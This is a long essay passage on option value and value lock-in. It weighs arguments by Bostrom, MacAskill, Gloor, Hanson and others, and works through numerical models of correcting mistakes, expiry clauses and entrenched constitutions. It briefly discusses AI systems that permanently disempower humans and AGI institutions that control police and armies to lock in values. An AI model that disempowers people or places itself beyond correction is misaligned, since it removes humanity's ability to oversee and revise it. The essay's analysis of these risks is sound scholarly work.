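In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) suggests that people may be badly confused about what is ultimately valuable and unable even to imagine the best futures. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but was dismally flawed. Bostrom therefore sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

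He hopes humanity will gain far better judgement, better coordination, and more technology and resources without corrupting its values. To do so, it has to avoid every existential catastrophe, by which he means extinction or any permanent and drastic failure to realise humanity's potential, such as endless stagnation or an irreversibly flawed society.

Other writers turned this into an argument about extinction. Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), cites MacAskill's 2014 remark that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later or greatly reduce its numbers. Extinction would remove that choice, so even people who suspect that the future will be bad seem to have a reason to prevent extinction for now and let better-informed descendants decide. Burri's argument about the patient with an incurable disease has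 the same form.

Rozendal grants that the future is uncertain and that extinction is more or less irreversible. But an option is valuable only if somebody will be able and willing to use it when the information arrives. The planner in Arrow and Fisher's model meets this condition automatically, because the same planner decides in both periods, but humanity may not meet it. Rozendal thinks humanity is unlikely to be in a terrible future if it is both able and willing to change course.

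### Bad motives, lost control and distance

Critics of the survival argument give different reasons why nobody would use the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, emphasise motives. They consider the decision whether to settle space, which could multiply suffering as well as happiness. To hold back for moral reasons, future people would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, the will to act against their own economic interests, and enough coordination to stop anyone from going ahead alone. If they fell just short on any of these, they would not use the option. People who met all the conditions would probably settle space fairly well anyway, whereas most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents.

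They illustrate this with invented figures for the value of settling space. On a "disvalue-focused" view, preventing bad things matters much more than creating good ones, while a "balanced" view also gives weight to the good ones.

| | Indifferent agents in charge | Good agents in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is −3.75. Good agents would hold back if the disvalue-focused view were right. That changes the −10 to zero and raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5 units. If indifferent agents also held back whenever settlement would be bad, the average would be 25, so the option provides less than a tenth of the possible gain. In a separate model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put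 option value at 0.07. They still favour reducing extinction risk, but largely for other reasons.

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, is more worried about losing control. He expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, after which compassionate people no longer have control. Such people might still exist and know exactly what was wrong. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence that pursues goals unrelated to human values and creates suffering minds because they are useful to it. Gloor argues that leaving the problem to wise descendants means acting on concern about suffering only in the future where it is "least needed".

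DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) adds that correction could fail without bad motives or a takeover. If people settle distant parts of space before reflecting together for long enough, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. One civilisation might correct a mistake at home while the others continued to make it. DiGiovanni also mentions that AI systems might permanently disempower humans, which is closer to Gloor's concern.

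These failures call for different remedies. More knowledge does not help if the problem is people's motives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. If the danger is loss of control, the priority is to keep decisions with people who can still revise them. If the problem is distance, reflection should come before anyone leaves for space, and the paper suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources there.

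### Severe mistakes in the standard example

Suppose that mistakes in the standard example vary in severity. Nine wrong changes in ten do 1 unit of harm a year, and society corrects them after 50 years. The tenth does 91 units of harm a year, and nobody ever corrects it. The chance that the change is wrong is still 30%, and the average harm from a wrong change is still 10 units a year, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10.

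| If the change is wrong | Expected harm if permanent | Expected harm if open |
|---|---|---|
| Mild mistake (27% chance overall) | 270 | 13.5 |
| Severe mistake (3% chance overall) | 2,730 | 2,730 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,743.5 |

Society still corrects 90% of its mistakes, but the corrected ones account for only 9% of the harm, so openness now saves about 257 units, compared with 2,850 when society corrected every mistake after 50 years. The open version is worth about 4,257 units instead of 6,850, and its break-even confidence rises from 5% to 48%. Being able to undo a change is therefore no longer enough reason to try one that is probably wrong.

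Mistaken reversals can also cancel the advantage of openness much more easily. About 37 years without a good change is now enough, compared with about 400 before. A single gap as long as the 46 years between France's restoration of slavery in 1802 and its second abolition in 1848 would make permanence the better choice.

A simple count of mistakes overstates how much correction saves. Mild mistakes are in force for 5% of the period and severe ones for all of it, so the average mistake is in force for 14.5%. Putting that average into the time-in-force formula gives a saving of 2,565 units, ten times too much. Weighting each mistake by the harm it does each year raises the average time in force to about 91% of the period.

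Waiting holds up better than reversible adoption. Waiting until year 50 to learn the truth is still worth 6,650 units, however severe a mistake would have been. Reversible adoption was slightly better than waiting when every mistake was correctable, but it is now worth over 2,000 units less. The value of waiting assumes that later judges can recognise the severe mistakes. If they could spot only the mild ones, waiting would be worth about 4,057 units, hardly more than adopting the change permanently today.

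These results depend on the assumption that society is less likely to correct severe mistakes than mild ones. If it corrected both equally well, openness would again save 2,850 units, however unevenly the harm was spread.

### How strong the link is

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of why a terrible world would be so terrible if its inhabitants were able to reflect and coordinate. That is a fair question about a world that has been terrible for a long time, but part of the link between terrible worlds and failed correction is a selection effect. Suppose ten possible histories each begin with an equally severe mistake, and society corrects it after 50 years in six of them. The four worst histories are then those in which the mistake is never corrected. Someone who studied only those four would conclude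 that correction always fails when it matters, even though it prevented 57% of the harm across all ten histories over 1,000 years. To show that openness is worth little, critics need reasons to think severe mistakes are harder to correct from the start.

Bad motives, lost control and distance are reasons to think correction might fail in the worst futures. The history of slavery gives them some support, since slavery lasted for thousands of years partly because the people it harmed had so little power. DiGiovanni uses factory farming as an example of suffering on a vast scale. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. If this is a grave wrong, societies with a free press and regular elections have been slow to correct it, and the victims can neither vote nor rebel. So a severe mistake can persist without a dictator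 or a takeover.

The forced sterilisation laws are evidence on the other side, because the United States and Sweden ended them even though they severely wronged people with little power. These few cases suggest that severity makes correction harder, but they are far from showing that it makes correction impossible.

Gloor himself thinks that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly. He gives three reasons:

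- Some risk of very bad outcomes would remain even after long and careful reflection, and people could still reduce it.
- Later generations will know more. They might discover, for instance, that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe is a bigger danger than causing it.
- If many people come to believe, after reflection, that creating good lives matters greatly, the future is probably better by that standard than it looks today, because those people will be trying to create such lives.

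The third reason is another case in which multiplying averages gives the wrong answer, because what people value and what they bring about tend to be correlated. Gloor argues against the claim that someone with as little as 1–20% confidence that creating good lives is important should make preventing extinction a top priority. He thinks option value cannot support that claim, but becomes highly relevant once such confidence is reasonably large.

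### Survival and value changes are different choices

The objection concerns a very unusual option. To use it, humanity would have to give up settling space or even bring about its own end, which would take near-universal agreement. Undoing a value change, however, may take only a new majority in parliament or a generation that stops enforcing a norm. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* worried that its title would lead people to think preserving options is pointless in general, when the argument concerned only extinction.

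Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that option value is larger when people are unsure which moral view is right but fairly optimistic about their descendants than when they doubt that their descendants will be altruistic at all. In the standard example, a society debates a reform openly and is 70% confident in it. Its doubt is purely moral, so it is in the more favourable position, at least at first.

A wise and free society may not stay that way, because some value changes weaken the means of correcting them. Critics remain free to argue against a mistaken norm about inheritance, but not against one that treats dissent as a crime. For changes that restrict criticism in this way, the severe case in the calculation is realistic even if the society is wise and free when it adopts them.

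Another comment on the same post raises the problem that, even if nobody loses control, people who reflect carefully might still endorse harsh retribution or accept a risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter trusts option value most when their own options stay open, and much less when humanity will do the choosing. This is the earlier worry about value drift, except that later generations may disagree with the person relying on them even if values haven't changed.

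Bostrom's original argument holds up against much of this criticism. Rozendal correctly objects that preventing extinction cannot guarantee a wise humanity. But Bostrom also wanted humanity to avoid corrupting its values, and he counted irreversibly flawed futures as existential catastrophes. His argument supports protecting the ability to correct mistakes, and survival is only one part of that.

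Even a small improvement in that ability is valuable. If society had a one in ten chance of correcting a severe mistake after 50 years, instead of none, it would save another 259 units, slightly more than it saves by correcting every mild mistake. So the fact that correction is rare in the worst cases is a reason to invest in making it more likely, if that can be done.

### Permanence or early action

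The calculation gives some indirect support to the idea that a society should stop worrying about openness and make its best values permanent, since openness has an advantage of only 257 units and mistaken reversals can easily outweigh it. But permanence leaves the expected 2,730 units of severe harm unchanged, and it makes the mild mistakes last too.

Halving the share of wrong cases that are severe, from one in ten to one in twenty, would save the society about 1,364 units if the rest were mild and correctable. That is more than five times what openness saves. The society might do this by redesigning the change to drop the parts that would silence critics, or to exempt people who could not object.

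Sometimes the society should reject the change. If a severe mistake did 300 units of harm a year instead of 91, the permanent version would be worth −2,270 units and the open version about −2,014. If every mistake were corrected after 50 years, the open version would instead be worth more than 6,500 units. Planning to review the change later therefore doesn't justify accepting it when the review would fail in the cases that make the change dangerous.

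Gloor and *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* both recommend working in advance to prevent the worst outcomes, because later generations may be unable to. Neither recommends increasing the risk of extinction. For AI, Gloor favours systems that people can still correct, and more time to think. He also warns against trying to specify human values fully in early designs. A system with almost the right values could do more harm than one with unrelated goals, for example by creating vast numbers of minds whose suffering its designers had failed to recognise. Well-meant attempts to make good values permanent can therefore produce severe mistakes.

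The best case for permanence is that it might prevent something worse, a possibility that the Forum post's author also mentions in reply to a reader. Suppose that leaving a value open adds 0.3% to the chance that some group replaces it with a severe and permanent mistake, a loss of 91,000 units. The expected loss is 273 units, more than the 257 that openness saves. But the institutions needed to make a value permanent could also add 0.3% to the chance that somebody later uses them for a terrible purpose, which would weaken the case for permanence just as much. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so the calculation favours permanence only when there is a specific reason to think that permanence prevents more dangers than it creates.

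A thought experiment in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how such protection can do more harm than good. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future would be worth 100 units without either the risk or the government, accepting the government yields 95 and refusing it yields an expected 99. A permanent government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. A temporary one could be worthwhile even at 1%, provided that it really did give up its powers once the danger had passed.

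## What makes values permanent and how commitments can stay open to review

A temporary world government is safer than a permanent one only if its leaders step down when their term ends, and by then they may have found ways to stay. Other changes become permanent without anyone intending it, because reversing them gets harder every year or because the people who could reverse them no longer want to.

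### How a change becomes hard to undo

Everyday choices can make changes harder to reverse. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's observation that many small choices tend to move in the same direction. Within a few decades, they often add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse.

Suppose the mistaken change in the standard example would cost 100 units to undo at first, and that this cost doubles every ten years as people build laws and careers around it. Undoing the change after 50 years would cost 3,200 units and prevent 9,500 units of harm, so it would still be worthwhile. After about 65 years, undoing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The people alive at the time would probably give up much sooner. If they counted only the 500 units of harm they would avoid over the next 50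 years, they would stop being willing to undo the change after about 23 years.

People also protect the values they hold. In his 2025 essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill describes preferences that include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and never to lose that desire. He also gives examples of rulers who protected their values by force. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But force doesn't always work for long. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

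MacAskill calls one route to permanence "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a new world government will very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and use those 20 to secure another 40. Suppose each attempt to secure a term has a 90% chance of success. A government that can secure only ten years at a time needs 100 successes to last 1,000 years, and its chance of lasting that long is less than one in 30,000. If each term is twice as long as the one before, seven successes are enough, and the chance is about 48%.

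The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone has the means to stay in power indefinitely. Entrenchment can also deepen over time, as when a group first secures only its own position and later makes particular laws permanent.

### Technologies that could hold values in place

Past rulers rarely kept this up for long. They died, they could not choose what their successors would value, and inventions and invasions upset their plans. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove most of these limits. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

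MacAskill's most detailed mechanism is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant power could write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that system control of the police and army. Storing copies in several places would protect it from accidents. As the working systems learned and changed, the original could be used to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that such institutions could faithfully pursue a wide variety of goals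 until some outside force stopped them.

Very long lives would let the first people to hold power after AGI keep it indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A regime could get much the same result by designing future citizens who were certain to approve of it, and it would then have no need to spy on them. Free societies could also make their values permanent by designing their successors. Moral progress may depend partly on new generations who never shared their elders' views, and people who can choose what their successors value might end it without meaning to. People may also learn to modify themselves. A believer could make her faith immune to evidence, perhaps because her neighbours expected it as proof of loyalty.

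MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions. Inventions would stop upsetting the social order once there was little left to invent, and a single dominant power would have no rivals. Even without such a power, conquest might end if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between star systems.

He estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A one in three chance that events this century settle the outcome completely, and a two in three chance that they settle nothing, would produce a fall of that size. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

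Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, objects that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software also rots in practice, even though it doesn't age. The 2025 essay partly answers this objection, because no firm or city has ever had an exact copy of its founders' minds to check itself against. The answer works only if engineers can build systems whose goals stay the same while everything else changes, and Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that. He also notes that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though that would be too late to help people living under it before then.

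Permanent enforcement also requires an enforcer that nobody can overthrow. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) point out that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which nobody has ever had. They argue that elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent such an institution from arising, and they see no reason why the members of a plural society would agree to create one. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) makes a related complaint about MacAskill's book. MacAskill's example of an open period is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, but Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. He thinks that the absence of an empire helped keep many schools of thought alive, and that MacAskill pays too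 little attention to the institutions that could do the same without constant war.

In MacAskill's later essay, values can become permanent without a world ruler. A single country could lock in its own values, and several could do so side by side if defence were easy enough. More than one set of values would then survive, but that would not help people stuck in a country with bad ones.

### A chance that keeps coming back

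A society's values can also become permanent without a powerful group planning it. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* considers a social movement that repeatedly gets the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, such as allying with a political party. If the probability of taking the step never falls below some minimum, however small, a movement that survives long enough will almost certainly take it eventually. Each time the movement holds back, it can still take the step later, and once it does, it cannot easily return.

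If the chance each year is h, the probability of having taken the step within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

| Chance each year | Within 100 years | Within 300 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying above some minimum. If the chance starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, the probability that the movement ever takes the step is only about 39%, however long it lasts. A society could reduce the chance this way if every narrow escape led it to build better safeguards.

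The argument applies to good steps as well as bad ones, so it doesn't show that the end state will be worse. Schubert and Garfinkel conclude that a movement should think carefully about whether it wants to reach that state, since it is heading there by default. The argument also means that a society that wants to keep its values open to revision needs more than a general preference for openness, because it has to make permanence increasingly hard to choose.

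### Expiry dates, interim agreements and entrenched law

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators reauthorise them. If AI makes history move much faster, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computation. The essay quotes a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Jefferson took this figure from mortality tables, which suggested that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead 19 years later.

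A law with an expiry clause lapses unless it is renewed. Opponents of a mistaken law therefore only have to stop its renewal, rather than assemble a majority to repeal it. But a good law can lapse just as easily, through neglect or because a minority blocks the vote.

An interim agreement sets a date for renegotiation without necessarily ending the arrangement on that date. Governments set up Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating a definitive version after five years, and the interim terms applied until that version came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An interim agreement can therefore make a worthwhile change possible as well as easier to correct. It protects a good arrangement from lapsing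 by accident, but it also lets a bad one continue until the parties agree on a replacement.

Constitutions usually make their provisions hard to change. Requiring a large majority for amendments protects good provisions from short-lived shifts in opinion, but it also protects bad ones when only a modest majority opposes them. An unamendable clause rules out any lawful change, so it prevents both mistaken reversals and corrections for as long as people obey it.

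These devices differ most when a society is divided. Suppose people review the change in the standard example every 50 years. If the change is good, there is a 50% chance at each review that a large majority supports it, a 40% chance that opinion is split and a 10% chance that a large majority opposes it. If the change is bad, the chances of large support and large opposition are swapped. Large majorities always get their way unless the clause is unamendable. Restoring a change takes as much support as the rule requires for adopting it.

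| Rule | If opinion is split | Good change in force | Bad change in force | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | The change lapses | 53% | 15% | 3,240 |
| Ordinary law | A narrow vote goes either way | 72% | 34% | 4,000 |
| Demanding amendment rule | Nothing changes | 85% | 24% | about 5,220 |
| Unamendable clause | Nothing changes | 100% | 100% | 4,000 |

The demanding rule does best because it ignores narrow votes, which in this example are no more reliable than a coin toss. It also screens changes before they start. If half of all proposals are good, a proposal that wins a large majority has an 83% chance of being good, compared with 70% for one that wins an ordinary vote.

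Expiry ends mistakes fastest but loses too many good changes. It does better than the demanding rule only if a mistake would do more than about 82 units of harm a year, over eight times what a good change would add. That fits MacAskill's suggestion that expiry clauses suit questions people aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems, where a mistake could be very large. An interim agreement that continues until the parties replace it resembles the third row, except that its date guarantees a review that might not otherwise happen.

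These results depend on large majorities being right five times as often as they are wrong, which is unlikely where most people share the same prejudices.

### Prohibition, slavery and the German constitution

The repeal of Prohibition is the best-known case of a society correcting something it had written into its constitution. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Prohibition had met that requirement when it was adopted. In 1930, Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the ban, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the required 36 of the 48 states had ratified it by that December. Once opinion had shifted far enough, the amendment rule delayed repeal by less than a year.

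Enslaved people, unlike opponents of Prohibition, could not vote, and the amendment rule worked very differently for slavery. In 1861, 15 of the 34 states allowed slavery. If all 15 had held out, the other states could not have abolished it by amendment until the Union had 60 states, and it has only 50 today. In the illustration above, if the people who profit from a bad change can prevent a large majority against it in nine out of ten reviews, and nobody restores the change once it is removed, it stays in force about 64% of the time instead of 24%.

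The Corwin Amendment, which both houses of Congress had approved by early March 1861, would have added another barrier by forbidding any future amendment that gave Congress power to interfere with slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. In his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making the protection "express, and irrevocable". A few states ratified the amendment before the war halted its ratification, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. The Corwin Amendment did not forbid its own repeal, so a later generation might have found a lawful way around it, but only with the consent of states that wanted to keep slavery. Congress set no deadline for ratification, so the proposal technically remains open.

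An earlier protection for slavery did have an end date. The original Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment that would change this. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The clause prevented a correction for twenty years, but because it expired, opponents of the trade could ban imports without the slave states' consent.

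Germany's experience is the best argument for an unamendable clause. In March 1933, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Act received the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and intimidated others. Because this requirement had failed to protect democracy, the constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, or the division of the country into federal states. Parliament has amended the rest more than 60 times. A separate article allows the German people to replace the whole constitution by a free decision, so even the protected principles can be lawfully changed.

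The German clause has survived for 77 years, but no government has seriously tried to break it. It restricts later majorities, as the Corwin Amendment would have, but it also protects elections, through which voters can find and correct mistakes in nearly everything else. The Corwin Amendment offered no such protection and would have entrenched slavery, whose victims had no vote.

Any legal protection also depends on the constitution that contains it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated the life expectancy of a national constitution at 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Many end in coups, wars or revolutions, which remove good and bad provisions alike. The three also found that flexible constitutions tend to last longer. If people cannot amend a constitution, they may replace it, so an unamendable clause can shorten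 the life of what it protects.

So far, no written clause has been permanent in the sense used in the standard example. An AGI that controlled the police and army could make one permanent, because it would prevent revolution and replacement, the last remedies for a mistake that the law does not let people correct. A clause modelled on Germany's would be much riskier under such enforcement than Germany's was in 1949.

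### Can openness be permanent?

Legislators can repeal a rule that keeps laws open to review, just as they can repeal any other rule. Suppose a law comes up for renewal every 20 years, and each time there is a 5% chance that legislators make it permanent. Over 1,000 years, or 50 renewals, the chance that they make it permanent at some point is 92%. A society that wants to keep its laws open to review for that long therefore needs a safeguard for review that is hard to remove.

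MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he gives the example of the US Constitutional Convention. The delegates debated for nearly four months in 1787 and agreed on procedures that allowed free debate and later amendments. He says this locked in "a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself", unlike a constitution that gave one family absolute power.

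The paradox is less troubling than it sounds, because a commitment to elections and free speech leaves people able to notice its faults and argue for changing it. Goldstein and Salib add that democracy can correct errors even if voters know little about policy, since they need only notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The two authors expect this to matter more in the future, because policy will be more uncertain and bad rulers could live much longer.

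Openness is still not morally neutral. Someone who believes in hereditary rule, or in a revealed law that nobody may question, would see permanent free debate as a moral mistake. If such a person is right, entrenching openness is a moral sign error. Openness could also prevent a society from permanently protecting a good value that needs it, such as the ban on slavery. Both dangers are reasons to make the protection of openness hard to amend rather than impossible to amend, so that a large and lasting majority could still change it.

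Most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in resulted from conquest, and Schliesser thinks this should discourage anyone from joining "team lock-in". He also accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. That objection also applies to a small group that entrenches openness, however good its intentions. An interim agreement that many countries must ratify answers it better than a constitution written by a few philosophers, though future generations can't ratify it.

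Hanson worries that protecting openness would require dangerous powers. In the book, MacAskill suggests international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a firm from dominating a market. Hanson replies in his review that central powers strong enough to limit competition might themselves lock in a single set of values. Competition may also lead to uniform values in the long run, but he guesses that regulators would produce them much faster.

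In the interview, MacAskill also strongly opposes concentrated power. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values, and a ruler nobody can contradict has little reason to reflect on them. This reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because someone has to enforce any limit on powerful countries. Expiry clauses and amendment rules avoid much of this problem, because each country can adopt them without a world authority.

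### Viatopia and the long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to get close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims directly at an ideal society. Many utopias that earlier generations were confident about now look terrible. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", which solves urgent problems one at a time and which he thinks would give too little guidance if advanced AI raised many huge problems at once.

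His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants many different futures to remain possible and better arguments to win debates over time. The last item is enough stability that these structures "cannot be easily overturned", so viatopia itself involves a smaller version of the lock-in paradox.

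An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked MacAskill whether viatopianism was vacuous, since it amounts to little more than the view that society should get into a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill accepted that it was mainly a framework for organising thought but argued that it had practical consequences. For example, a utopian might hand the future to an AI with one favourite moral theory, which viatopianism rules out. Someone who only wanted to cure diseases quickly might take greater risks with AI than a viatopian would.

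Goldstein and Salib question the threshold in MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia, which requires a society's expected value to be at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a well-meaning group that could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50%. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45%. Seizing power offers the only chance of a viatopia, but its expected value is 10%. They aren't sure which option MacAskill's view favours. The definition doesn't require maximising the chance of reaching the threshold, and someone choosing by expected value would keep democracy. But the example shows that "aim for viatopia" is an unsafe rule on its own.

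The best-known version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. Its supporters have suggested that it could last anywhere from centuries to a million years, according to *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021). Hanson argues that preventing every practically irreversible change for so long would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war would. People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

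Goldstein and Salib make the related point that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before such a change would have to stop even modest growth. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another Forum post, the author doubts that the reflection would go well, because competition rewards people for using information rationally. The post gives the example of Japan's centuries of seclusion, which to the author's knowledge produced no great advance. The author allows that moral truths might be different, since competition may do less to reveal them.

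Some commenters in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* say that the alternatives are worse, including destruction by AI. One would allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another replies that reversal is always a question of how much people would sacrifice for it, and that if any sacrifice is acceptable, perhaps nothing except extinction is truly irreversible. Their exchange reveals a weakness in the proposal. A reflection that forbids every change that is hard to reverse would need the government Hanson fears. If it forbids only strictly irreversible changes, a society could drift into changes that are too hard for anyone to undo in practice.

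MacAskill's post *Bootstrapping to viatopia* offers a more modest plan that makes good use of lock-in escape velocity. A leading country could pause advanced AI development for a month, then decide whether it needed another month, and later perhaps several more. A convention of all countries might write a constitution that lasted only a year. A January 2026 note from Forethought describes a version in which the United States would commit in advance to holding a one-month pause and convention once experts judged that AI progress had begun to accelerate explosively. According to the note, the leading country might see little reason to stop, but pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its technology or attack first. One reader objected that the explosion might never come, and that countries waiting for it might neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

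Short renewable pauses also answer part of Hanson's objection. If a pause ends unless people vote to extend it, a small group with a veto can end it but cannot prolong it. People could still grow attached to a static world and renew the pause every time. One commenter on MacAskill's post similarly argues that the constitutions could lock the world in for a month, then a year, then longer. The plan therefore needs a limit on how much each extension can exceed the last, and a default that ends the pause when people disagree.
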